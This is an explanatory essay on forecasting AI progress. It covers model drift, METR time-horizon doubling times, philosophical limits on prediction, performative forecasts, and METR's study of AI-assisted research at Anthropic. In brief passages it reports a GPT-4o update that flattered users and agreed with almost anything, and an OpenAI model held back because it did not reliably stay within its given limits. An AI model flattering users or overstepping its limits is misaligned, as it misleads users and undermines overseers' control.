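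The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the model's behaviour had changed but its capability might not have. In an early version of the experiment, all the test numbers were prime. The March model nearly always answered "prime" and the June model nearly always answered "composite", so a change in the model's usual answer looked like a large loss of mathematical ability. The programs failed mostly because the June model put formatting marks around its code, and a user could delete those marks. The objection is right about capability, but the change could still have broken business software that fed GPT-4's output straight into another program.

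Later cases involved developers' mistakes. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter users and agree with almost anything they wrote. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Its automatic tests and a trial with a small share of users had gone well, although some expert testers had felt something was slightly off. In September 2025 Anthropic explained that three software faults had made Claude's answers worse for several weeks, although the model itself had not changed. In the worst hour, one fault sent 16% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a different purpose.

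Some products now change continuously by design. In September 2025, Cursor, which makes a code editor, described how it retrains the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. About every two hours, it releases a version, records which suggestions users accept and trains the next version on those records. The version it described made 21% fewer suggestions than the one before, and users accepted them 28% more often. Unlike a dated snapshot, a version of such a product doesn't last long enough for an outside evaluation.

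These changes add little error to most forecasts of capability. They matter much more for predicting everyday reliability, which a company can lower by accident and raise again a week later.

### What outsiders cannot see

Public results also leave out models that companies haven't released. The METR staff who saw Anthropic's internal data estimated that, on Anthropic's own index, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). The technical report for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given a figure of 1.7, and METR says its own is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

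thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the extra models change the interpretation. With public models alone, someone could argue that Mythos Preview was a one-off jump and that progress otherwise continued at its old rate. Results from the internal models make that argument much harder to maintain. The numbers give weaker support than this suggests, though. METR's 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so 1.7 is well inside it, and the Haiku report had already estimated a considerable speed-up without the extra models.

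Outsiders can't examine the data. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than METR would like.

Outsiders also have to guess at release decisions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company released Astra first to a limited set of organisations and then to paying subscribers over the following days. Its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due to go on public sale in October. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that OpenAI cancelled the release because the model did not reliably stay within the limits it had been given. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

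A forecaster predicting in August what the public could buy in October would have had to predict the result of a safety test and how managers would respond to it. The cancellation made much less difference to forecasts about the end of the year.

### Revising forecasts continuously

*We need Git for AI Timelines* proposes that forecasters publish their predictions the way programmers publish code. Git is a system that records every change to a set of files, who made it and why. Each forecaster would keep a small file with probabilities for an agreed event, such as the arrival of an automated coder, revise it whenever the evidence changed, and explain each revision in a short note. Readers could then compare forecasters and see what had changed their minds.

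The post considers why a forecast was revised as much as when. About half of Kokotajlo's 18-month change came from shortening the tasks an AI must be able to complete to count as an automated coder, from three years of human work to one. He said he did this because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The post asks what exactly had impressed him, and when.

A member of the AI Futures Project replied in the comments that the project could do part of this on its own by updating its website whenever someone changed a parameter. The member was cautious about promising to do so because frequent updates could become a burden. A shared platform for many forecasters would need others to join.

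Forecasters who revise after every release will also sometimes treat one unusual model as a new trend, a risk the post illustrates unintentionally. It calculated a doubling time of 34 to 45 days from Opus 4.6's 80% time horizon of 70 minutes and a guess of 180 to 240 minutes for Mythos Preview. METR later measured 186 minutes, near the low end of the guess, so the calculation held up. But a doubling time of 45 days would multiply the time horizon by about 275 in a year, whereas a doubling time of 3.6 months would multiply it by 10. One commenter objected that Mythos Preview's jump came from a one-time increase in size, though others expected further increases. Forecasters could limit the error by recording each new result immediately but changing their estimated growth rate more slowly.

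### Whether the delay explains the misses

A delay biases a forecast only if the forecaster ignores it. Someone who knows that a time horizon measurement is six months old can multiply it by the expected growth since then. A one-year forecast from that data is then an 18-month forecast, which is less certain but not necessarily too low.

How much uncertainty old data add to a forecast depends on how well the forecaster knows the growth rate. With fresh data and a doubling time between 3.6 and 7 months, METR's time horizon should grow by a factor of 3.3 to 10 in a year. With six-month-old data, the forecast has to cover 18 months, and the same doubling times give a factor of 6 to 32. Even with fresh data, a forecaster would be slow to detect a change in the growth rate. If the doubling time fell from seven months to 3.6 tomorrow, the time horizon would take more than seven months to reach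 twice what the old trend predicted. METR's confidence intervals are so wide that a forecaster could easily need that long to be sure of the change, even if there were no delay in testing.

If LEAP's experts had kept their old starting value of 1.5 hours but used a doubling time of 3.6 months, they would have predicted about 7.6 hours by December, slightly more than with the up-to-date value and their old growth rate. If the faster rate is right, their out-of-date starting value and their slow growth rate therefore lowered the forecast by similar amounts.

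Most of the other misses have little to do with old data. Steinhardt's contestants knew the best score on MATH when they made their forecasts, which were still far too low. AI Digest's readers had older information than LEAP's panel but forecast FrontierMath better. Their forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high, whereas old data would have made it too low.

Delays also matter less where progress is slower. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete reliably in real research grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would suggest. But even there, old figures can be far off. OpenAI estimates that agents completed 13% of its researchers' four-to-eight-hour tasks in March and 35% in October. A manager who planned October's work from the March figure would have expected agents to complete fewer than half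 as many of these tasks as they could.

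## The view that some advances cannot be foreseen in principle

Better statistics and fresher data would reduce the difficulties described so far, but some arguments apply even to a forecaster who knows everything about today's systems. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict how knowledge will grow. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued that nobody can predict every action of an agent more capable than they are. Some economists have worried since the 1920s that a published forecast changes the events it describes.

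### Popper on the growth of knowledge

Popper's target was historicism, his name for theories that claim to have found the laws of history and to predict its next stages from them. Marx's theory that capitalism must give way to socialism is a well-known example. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper condensed his argument into five steps, which McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's “Historicism”*, examines in turn:

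1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theory of history that makes predictions as physics does.
5. So historicism fails, because its aim was to build such a theory.

Few people would dispute the first step, and most of the argument rests on the second. Suppose a forecaster predicts next year's best training method in full, including how to carry it out. Developers could read the forecast and use the method today, so it would no longer be next year's discovery. Popper found this kind of reasoning convincing but admitted that it was not a logical proof. He worked out a formal proof separately, and a blog post, *Can we predict the future course of history?*, quotes his summary that no scientific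 predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. One person can still predict another's results, as when a teacher already knows the answer to a student's problem, but nobody has that advantage when the answer is new to everyone.

The argument is much weaker against predictions that leave out the details. People can often tell that someone will solve a problem, and roughly when, without knowing the solution. A doctor in 1850 could have predicted that doctors would find a way to see a broken bone without cutting the patient open, but not that they would use X-rays, which Wilhelm Röntgen discovered in 1895. Demis Hassabis likewise didn't need a proof to suggest when AI might solve a Millennium Prize Problem.

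McDonough illustrates the third step with Thomas Malthus, who compared population growth with the food supply and predicted mass starvation. Malthus couldn't have known what people would later learn about producing food, but he could have assumed that farming would keep improving. Cotra did this for AI when she assumed a steady yearly gain from better algorithms. Her rate was too low, but she could have chosen a higher one without knowing what the algorithms would be.

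Forecasts based on the rate of discovery are more reliable when progress comes from many small discoveries. Suppose next year's progress depends on 100 independent improvements, each worth one point with a 50% chance of being found. The total will usually be within 10 points of 50. If progress depends on a single discovery worth 100 points, with the same 50% chance, the average is still 50, but the total will be either 0 or 100. Reasoning models looked like a large discovery, but the trend that Ho and colleagues fitted to earlier models came close to the following year's results.

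Popper thought his argument refuted historical predictions only to the extent that new knowledge influences the predicted events, and he accepted predictions that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss was conditional in this sense, because it assumed a fixed training method and a known amount of computation. Systems released in the next few months probably depend mostly on methods developers already have, so Popper's argument matters less for them than for systems ten years away.

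### Yudkowsky on stronger players

Yudkowsky's argument starts from Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site to which he contributed, contains the main steps. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play equally well by making the same moves. Its programmers couldn't play that well, so they couldn't have predicted all its moves unaided. But they knew that it would try to win, and they could predict the consequences of its moves better than the moves themselves. Vingean uncertainty is named after Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who described how hard it is to write about intelligences greater than one's own.

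According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, as people become more confident of a chess program's strength, they become surer that it will win and less sure of its next move. Chess ratings quantify the expected result without predicting any moves. On the usual scale, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% of the available points.

Individual moves are still partly predictable under this argument. A weak player can predict many of a strong player's moves, such as recapturing a queen, and can give probabilities for the rest. Deep Blue's programmers could have found its likely move in any position by running another copy of the program. Evaluators do much the same when they test a snapshot of a model, but nobody can run a model that its developers haven't trained yet.

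The argument also does not help anyone forecast capability. We can predict that Deep Blue will beat a club player because we know from earlier games how strong it is, but the strength of next year's AI systems is what forecasters are trying to find out.

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, extends the idea from single moves to everything an agent might do. He calls an agent uncontainable when a person can't hold all its possible strategies in mind or say precisely what it can and can't do. Whether an agent is uncontainable depends on the domain. A novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that the program won't knock the board over.

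### How much Yampolskiy's proof adds

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, applied similar reasoning to decisions of every kind. *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) defines unpredictability as our inability to predict "precisely and consistently" which actions an intelligent system will take, even if we know its final goals. His proof is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions. He used the proof again in *On Controllability of AI* (2020).

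This proves little beyond the chess case. It shows at most that nobody can predict all of a superintelligence's decisions. A person who predicted 99% of them might still be far less capable, because the superintelligence's whole advantage could lie in the other 1%. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions can still do better than chance. The proof also assumes a system smarter than any person. Current systems are much better at some tasks than at others, so it applies to them in particular domains at most. And it concerns what a system known to be superior will do, not what next year's systems will be able to do.

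Yampolskiy also cites two ideas from the theory of computation. Rice's theorem states that no method can decide, for every possible program, whether the program will show a particular non-trivial behaviour, but a developer doesn't need a method that works for every program. Stephen Wolfram's principle of computational irreducibility holds that some programs behave in complex ways that nobody can predict without running them. Yet Yampolskiy also reports Israeli and Goldenfeld's finding that some irreducible processes become predictable when described in less detail. Supporters of extrapolation make a similar claim about AI when they forecast an index rather than the answer to each test question.

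### Outcomes, means and new abilities

"An AI system will solve the Navier–Stokes problem by 2030" is a prediction about an outcome. To also predict how the system will solve it, a forecaster would have to give the steps of the proof, and anyone who could do that would already have solved the problem. Popper's and Yudkowsky's arguments are both strongest when applied to predictions of how a problem will be solved.

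Predicting which new abilities will appear is harder to classify. The forecaster has to think of an ability and then estimate the chance that a system will have it by a certain date. The estimate is difficult for practical reasons, such as the sudden jumps in single skills discussed earlier. Popper's argument applies to thinking of the ability. The forecaster can often do this by describing the result, as with the broken bone, but some abilities will depend on ideas that nobody has had yet, so any list of future abilities may be incomplete.

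Old lists can give some idea of how much a new one will miss. Suppose a regulator has listed possible dangerous abilities every January for five years, and each December has found that about a quarter of the abilities that came to matter were not on the list. It could expect next year's list to have similar gaps and keep some staff and money free to deal with them, even though it couldn't name the missing abilities.

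### Forecasts that change what happens

A forecast can itself add to the new knowledge that makes it fail. McDonough points out that capitalists could read Marx and correct the weaknesses he saw in capitalism, which made the revolution he predicted less likely. According to *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible for this reason. If forecasters adjust a forecast to allow for the public's reaction, the public may react to the adjusted forecast too, and so on without end.

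In AI, a forecast that draws attention to a benchmark could encourage developers to train for it, which would help the forecast come true. A company or government could also pause development because of a warning, which would make the warning false.

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, showed that a public prediction can still come true even if people react to it. Herbert Simon reached a similar result for election forecasts in the same year. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a simple version:

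y = R(ŷ)

Here ŷ is the published forecast, y is the outcome, and the response function R gives the outcome that follows each forecast. Both numbers lie between 0 and 1. A forecast is correct if R(ŷ) = ŷ. The theorem guarantees at least one correct forecast if R is continuous, meaning that the outcome never jumps when the forecast changes slightly. The outcome can't be lower than a forecast of 0 or higher than a forecast of 1, so the two must be equal for some forecast from 0 to 1.

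For example, suppose a company has an 80% chance of releasing a model by June if nobody publishes a forecast. Opposition to a published forecast lowers that chance by half a point for each percentage point in the forecast, so R(ŷ) = 0.8 − 0.5ŷ. A published forecast of 80% would reduce the actual chance to 40%. A forecast of about 53% would be correct, because the opposition it provoked would reduce the chance to about 53%.

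A forecaster who knows R can calculate this number directly. In *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), Grunberg and Modigliani corrected the philosopher Roger Buck, who had thought that correct public prediction depended on a series of failed forecasts getting closer to the right one. If R(ŷ) = 1 − ŷ, a forecaster who starts at 80% and changes each forecast to match the last outcome will alternate between 80% and 20% forever, even though a forecast of 50% would be correct.

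### Whether the theorem's conditions hold for AI

The theorem applies only to outcomes with a minimum and a maximum, such as probabilities and benchmark scores. A time horizon has no upper limit, but a forecaster can instead predict the probability that it will exceed a given length.

Continuity is more doubtful, because only a few companies and governments make the important decisions, such as whether to pause the training of the most advanced models. Suppose a government will pause AI training whenever a respected forecast puts the chance of a dangerous ability at 50% or more. The actual chance is 10% with a pause and 70% without one. Any forecast below 50% is too low, and any other forecast is too high, so no correct public forecast exists. If thousands of people reacted at different thresholds, their combined response would be smoother. Henshel, cited in *Epistemic Limits of Empirical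 Finance* (2023), objected that continuous reactions describe social life poorly and that the theorem rarely applies.

Economists also disagree about how often a correct forecast exists. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, argued that in most cases where public predictions defeat themselves, at least one correct prediction still exists. But Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in a well-behaved economy, a statistically correct forecast may not exist unless forecasters base it on a very narrow class of data.

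Even if a correct forecast exists, someone has to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that forecasters in Grunberg and Modigliani's model must know how people will react to a published forecast, including how far they will believe it. That degree of belief would be hard to measure for AI warnings, since few of them are alike.

In Palacio-Vera's own model, the effect of a public forecast depends on how people respond to each other. "Trackers" do what they expect others to do, as in a bank run. "Hermits" do the opposite, like drivers who avoid a road because they expect it to be busy. If there are enough hermits, forecasters who can make a correct private forecast can also make a correct public one without knowing how much people believe them. If everyone is a tracker, a forecast can come true because everyone believes it. AI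 companies are probably closer to trackers if each speeds up because it expects its rivals to, so confident forecasts of fast progress could help cause that progress.

More recently, Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, without assuming continuity, that a forecaster who can choose forecasts partly at random and observe many results can learn to make forecasts that match outcomes on average. In the example of the government pause, the forecaster could publish 49% a little under two-thirds of the time and 50% otherwise. The average forecast and the average outcome would both be about 49%, although every individual forecast would be wrong. The guaranteed limit on the error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of observations, so making it ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as many observations. AI forecasters have far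 fewer comparable decisions to learn from.

Perdomo also shows that forecasts can match outcomes perfectly and still be useless. Suppose developers always put just enough effort into a benchmark to make the published probability of success true. Forecasts of 5%, 50% and 95% would then all be correct. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use the term "steering" for making predictions more accurate by changing the outcome rather than by learning more about it. A company that predicts its own benchmark score and then trains for that benchmark is partly steering.

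These effects are probably small for near-term capability. Ho and colleagues found little sign that developers inflate scores on the benchmarks they publicise, and AI Digest's respondents, who expected such tuning on SWE-bench Verified, forecast too high a score. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra's release in response to its own safety tests, not to a public forecast. A forecast published today has little time to affect a model due in two months. If the actual chance of an outcome is R(ŷ) = 0.8 − 0.02ŷ, where ŷ is the published forecast, then publishing a forecast of 80% lowers that chance only from 80% to 78.4%. The effect could be much larger for release dates and regulation, which a few managers or officials can change at short notice.

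### Rates, probabilities and bounds

Popper's argument rules out a reliably complete list of the abilities that future systems will have, but forecasters can still estimate rates of progress and probabilities without knowing what the next discovery will be. They can also set bounds on what any system could do, if they know enough about the domain it acts in. In an example Yampolskiy quotes from Arbital, chemists understand atoms well enough to be confident that no agent, however smart, can turn lead into gold by non-radioactive chemical reactions. Rules can set bounds too. The Clay institute requires a two-year wait before it awards a Millennium Prize for a new proof, so better mathematics alone can't win one sooner.

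We can be much less certain about the limits of an AI system's abilities in domains that people understand poorly. Arbital's example is human psychology, where many of the weaknesses people have discovered were surprising. We can therefore be much more confident about what an AI system can't do with a chemical reaction than about what it can't persuade someone to do.

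## Is the pace of progress steady or rising?

Forecasters can estimate a rate of progress without knowing what the next discovery will be, but they have to get the rate right. Researchers mostly agree that AI systems have improved faster since 2024 than before. Some think this faster rate has stayed much the same, some think it rose again in late 2025 because AI now helps to build AI, and some expect it to fall soon.

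### METR's doubling times

In 2025 Kwa and colleagues found that the longest 50% time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and suggested that the trend might recently have sped up. When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, it calculated a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues uses a suite with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). According to The Information's account of the results, relayed by Faisal in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), the doubling time is about 3.6 months, and recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

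A few of METR's rounded results, listed by Lee, show the pace rising. GPT-4, from March 2023, had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and o1, from December 2024, had one of about 40 minutes. That is 3.3 doublings in 21 months, or one every 6.3 months. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026, 14 months after o1, which is 4.2 more doublings, or one every 3.4 months. Lee calls o1 OpenAI's first reasoning model, so the faster growth coincides with a known change in how developers train models.

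METR's November figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, falls between its two January figures, whereas we might expect it to be shorter than both if growth had kept speeding up during 2026. This suggests a fast but fairly steady trend, though the tasks changed between the January and November estimates, and METR warns that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks. METR also didn't re-estimate pre-2023 models on the enlarged suite, so nobody can compare growth over the whole period on the same tasks.

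Small differences in doubling time soon become large differences in the forecast. The table starts from a horizon of 12 hours:

| Doubling time | Horizon after one year | Horizon after eighteen months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 39 hours | 71 hours |
| 131 days | 83 hours | 217 hours |
| 4 months | 96 hours | 272 hours |
| 3.6 months | 121 hours | 384 hours |
| 89 days | 206 hours | about 850 hours |

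The one-year forecasts range from one to five 40-hour weeks of work. METR has published evidence for both ends of that range.

GPT-6 Astra came out about seven months after Opus 4.6. If its time horizon is 40 hours, the best horizon rose from Opus 4.6's estimated 12 hours to 40, doubling roughly every four months. But METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from about 5.3 to 66 hours. The low end would imply a doubling time of 2.4 months, and the high end would mean the horizon shrank.

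### Measuring near the top of the scale

METR estimates a model's horizon by finding tasks that it can do and harder ones that it can't. Lee explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which at the time took people at most about 30 hours, so there were few failures to limit the estimate from above. METR's Joel Becker told him that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate from 14.5 hours to about 8 or 20. The 14.5-hour figure appears to predate the correction in March. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, going from 8 to 20 hours would take nearly five months.

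Opus 4.6 looked less exceptional on the 80% horizon. Its 80% horizon was about 70 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon, when the usual ratio is a sixth to a quarter. At the usual ratio, its 50% horizon would have been five to seven hours. In the comments on *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January figures, a reader points out that Opus 4.6's 80% horizon lies close to a straight line through those of o3 and GPT-5.2. Another reader says that some METR staff suspected noise in the recent 50% estimates. But the 80% figures also jumped with the next model, Mythos Preview, which had an 80% horizon of 186 minutes.

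More long tasks would help, but they are expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so by Lee's calculation timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to do it. In the January suite, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated how long the rest would take. Even so, the extra tasks narrowed the uncertainty. The upper bound for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate on the old suite to 2.3 times on the new one.

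These errors affect the growth rate less than they affect each horizon. If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon doubles, and the whole line on a logarithmic graph moves up without changing slope. This is why ErnestScribbler could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 and hardly change the doubling time.

An error that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people to time the harder tasks. Suppose a task that took them 12 hours would take a typical professional 18, while the times for one-hour tasks were right. Progress from the one-hour tasks to the longer one would then be 4.2 doublings instead of 3.6, in the same number of months. The true doubling time would be about 14% shorter than the measured one, so METR would have underestimated the pace.

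Forecasters also can't tell from a well-measured slope whether it is about to change. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, another forum post, fits four growth curves to METR's January data and checks how well each predicts results left out of the fit. The curves do about equally well and are similar for the past, but they give very different forecasts.

### What other measures show

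Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applies a similar method to four measures of capability. Epoch AI fitted several curves to each measure, including a straight line and a hyperbola (a curve whose growth rate keeps rising), and compared how well they predicted data left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models. A single change in training method could have moved progress from one steady rate to a faster one, so this acceleration doesn't have to mean that growth is still speeding up.

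More recent index scores mostly suggest fast, steady progress. Epoch AI puts progress on its index at 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen at a rate of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the Russian site iXBT. At about 5 points per doubling of the time horizon, 14 points a year implies a doubling time of 4.3 months, and 16.4 implies 3.7. Both doubling times are close to METR's latest figure.

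The newest record doesn't fit that line as well. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 fifteen months later, a rate of 19 points a year. At 14 points a year, the record would have reached about 168. The extra 6 points could be the start of another acceleration, but in November Epoch AI also changed how it calculates the index, and one unusually strong model can put the record ahead of its trend for months.

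On OpenAI's own research work, the answer depends on how much reliability a forecaster asks for. The company's success rates for March and October 2026 (23% and 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks, 13% and 35% on four-to-eight-hour ones) are enough to draw rough versions of METR's curve, if we treat the tasks in each group as if they all had the length in the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale:

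| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. Agents improved more on long tasks than on shorter ones, which flattened the success curve, so it still crosses 80% at short tasks. The 80% figures are especially rough because they lie far outside the range of the data used here. But Naam, using OpenAI's fuller data and adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, also gets about 16 minutes. His case for slower real-world progress relies on this 80% horizon. Using the 50% horizon instead would show growth only moderately slower than METR's.

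OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved. The success rates understate the improvement if researchers began delegating harder tasks, and overstate it if they learned to avoid tasks that agents do badly.

### METR's study of Anthropic

The main evidence for a second acceleration comes from one company. METR's study of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR's staff saw test scores, records of computing use and efficiency, and forecasts for future models, and they interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. They published their conclusions on 5 November, including the 1.9-fold speed-up in Anthropic's own index since October 2025.

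METR's overall judgement differs slightly from that measurement. Most of the staff on the project think Anthropic is now improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German version of the report, adds that the team still disagreed considerably.

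METR had not expected a large acceleration. Research usually gets harder as people make the easier discoveries, and AI progress also depends on how fast companies can add computing power, so other inputs would have to grow very fast to double the pace. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. Anthropic's estimates had been rising, from at least 1.5 times in the September technical report for Opus 5.5 to 1.7 in the one for Haiku 5.5. Because these estimates share most of their data, their rise is weaker evidence of acceleration than a rise across separate measurements would be.

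The new data came largely from three unreleased models. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training one in July, another between August and September, and the third between September and October. Several strong models in a row are better evidence of a lasting change than a single one, which could be a fluke.

METR is confident that Anthropic's training computation did not start growing faster, which rules out the simplest explanation for the acceleration. 80,000 Hours reports that METR also considered a burst of hiring, a large new source of data and a research breakthrough. Any of these could have started the acceleration in late 2025, but METR did not think they could have sustained it for a year. Its best guess is that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, although Infobae reports that METR is very uncertain about that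 number. If it is right, Anthropic without AI's help would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of 1.9 times.

Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80%, and some of the remaining evidence is weak. In informal Slack polls, staff who used the strongest internal model estimated on average that it made them 12 times as productive, about double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR gives these answers little weight because people put little effort into them and because individual productivity is not the same as the company's overall speed.

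The amount of code merged is a more concrete measure. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's output under every economic model he tried.

A common formula from economics shows how this can happen even though coding is only part of the job. Suppose research output is proportional to codeᵃ, where a is the importance of coding and everything else stays the same. If a is one third, eight times as much code doubles the output, because 8^(1/3) = 2. The weak point is the assumption that code quality stays the same, because AI may write longer programs for the same purpose. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with him and that Claude checked the mathematics but no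 human besides him did.

Even if each researcher produces twice as much, the company may not progress twice as fast. Researchers still have to wait for experiments to run, and they compete for the same chips. Kwa's result therefore makes METR's estimate more plausible without confirming it.

### Spending and catching up

Naam thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. A company that starts behind can improve faster than the leaders for a while, because others have already shown what works. METR itself cautions that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low, which would make the later acceleration look larger.

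Catching up can explain a company's gains only while it is behind. Fable 5.2 took the record on Epoch AI's index in November 2026, so any gains that raise the record further will need another explanation.

Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their claim and METR's seem to conflict but may partly describe the same thing. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation, but companies also spend money on running agents. At OpenAI, the median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, up from $1,500 in September. An economist could count that money as an input, while METR would count the work it buys as help from AI. Naam says that Imas and Garicano's analysis leaves open how much of the gain came from AI.

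OpenAI is also a problem for METR's explanation. Its researchers use agents heavily too, and agent work there grew elevenfold, from half an eight-hour workday to 5.7 workdays per researcher per day. If help from agents has doubled the pace at Anthropic, we might expect a similar speedup at OpenAI, but its internal index has risen at only 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about 1.2 times Epoch AI's figure of 14.

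One possible answer is timing. OpenAI's figure is an average that includes months when agents did far less, and research done with their help takes time to reach a finished model. Anthropic's and Epoch AI's indexes may also measure different skills. Todd's best guess in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* is that Anthropic's index has more programming and agent tasks, while high scores on Epoch AI's depend more on mathematics. If Anthropic's models improved mainly at programming, its own index would show a larger acceleration than Epoch AI's.

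Todd gives more weight to Anthropic's index because programming skill matters most for AI that helps build AI. The same choice of tasks is a reason for caution when forecasting AI's use in other work. METR says its estimate could be too high because the index concentrates on checkable tasks. It also gives reasons the estimate could be too low, including signs that some growth rates have risen further in recent months and that the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact.

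The evidence that progress has sped up at Anthropic is fairly strong. The evidence that AI caused most of the speedup is weaker, and the evidence that the whole industry has sped up by a similar amount is weaker still. If the pace had doubled everywhere, Epoch AI's index would be rising by about 27 points a year and time horizons would be doubling roughly every two months, but neither has happened so far.

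### The case for a slowdown

*METR Time Horizons* argues that the fast trend depends on rapid growth in reinforcement learning, which must soon slow. Reinforcement learning used to take a small part of a developer's computing power, so developers could expand it very quickly. If it takes 1% of the total, a tenfold increase brings it to only about 10%, but another would take almost all of it. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as total computing power, which has historically grown three- or fourfold a year. On this argument, doubling times should return to about seven months in 2026 or 2027.

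The gains would remain after a slowdown. Two years at a doubling time of 3.5 months leave the horizon about ten times longer than two years at seven months. The post describes this as skipping ahead about two years of ordinary progress. It also mentions Toby Ord's view that recent gains came mostly from letting models use more computation per answer, which gets expensive and would also lead back to slower growth. Ryan Greenblatt has disputed that view.

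There was little sign of a slowdown by late 2026. METR's November figure of 3.6 months is almost the same as the 3.5 months the post calculated from the January estimates. An average over several years would be slow to reveal a change as recent as August, but the November record on Epoch AI's index was also above the trend. METR's staff looked for limits on progress at Anthropic and found no evidence that algorithms, data or computing power would seriously slow it in the next twelve months. Their understanding of these limits changed several times during the study, and they are not confident in that conclusion.

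The post also considers the opposite possibility, that AI will speed up research enough to raise the pace of progress. Its guess is that AI would make company research about twice as fast once models could do six-month tasks, which at the current pace would be in early 2028. METR thinks Anthropic reached about that speed-up in October 2026, when leading models had horizons of roughly a week. Either AI speeds up research this much far earlier than the post assumed, or METR has overestimated the speed-up or AI's part in it.

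### What to look for in 2027

The time horizon might start doubling faster even if AI doesn't help with research. Todd reports that many people expect this, because planning and correcting mistakes are general skills. A model that can keep a project on course for several weeks may need to learn little more to manage several months. Each doubling of the horizon would then be easier than the last.

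Suppose the horizon is 40 hours now and the next doubling takes 3.6 months. On a steady trend, every later doubling also takes 3.6 months. On an accelerating trend, each might take 10% less time than the one before. Since 3.6 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 36 months, this second curve would reach infinity in three years, so it can't hold for long, but it would look ordinary at first:

| Trend | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
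|---|---|---|
| Doubling time returns to 7 months | 131 hours | 431 hours |
| Doubling time stays at 3.6 months | 403 hours | about 4,100 hours |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 576 hours | about 55,000 hours |

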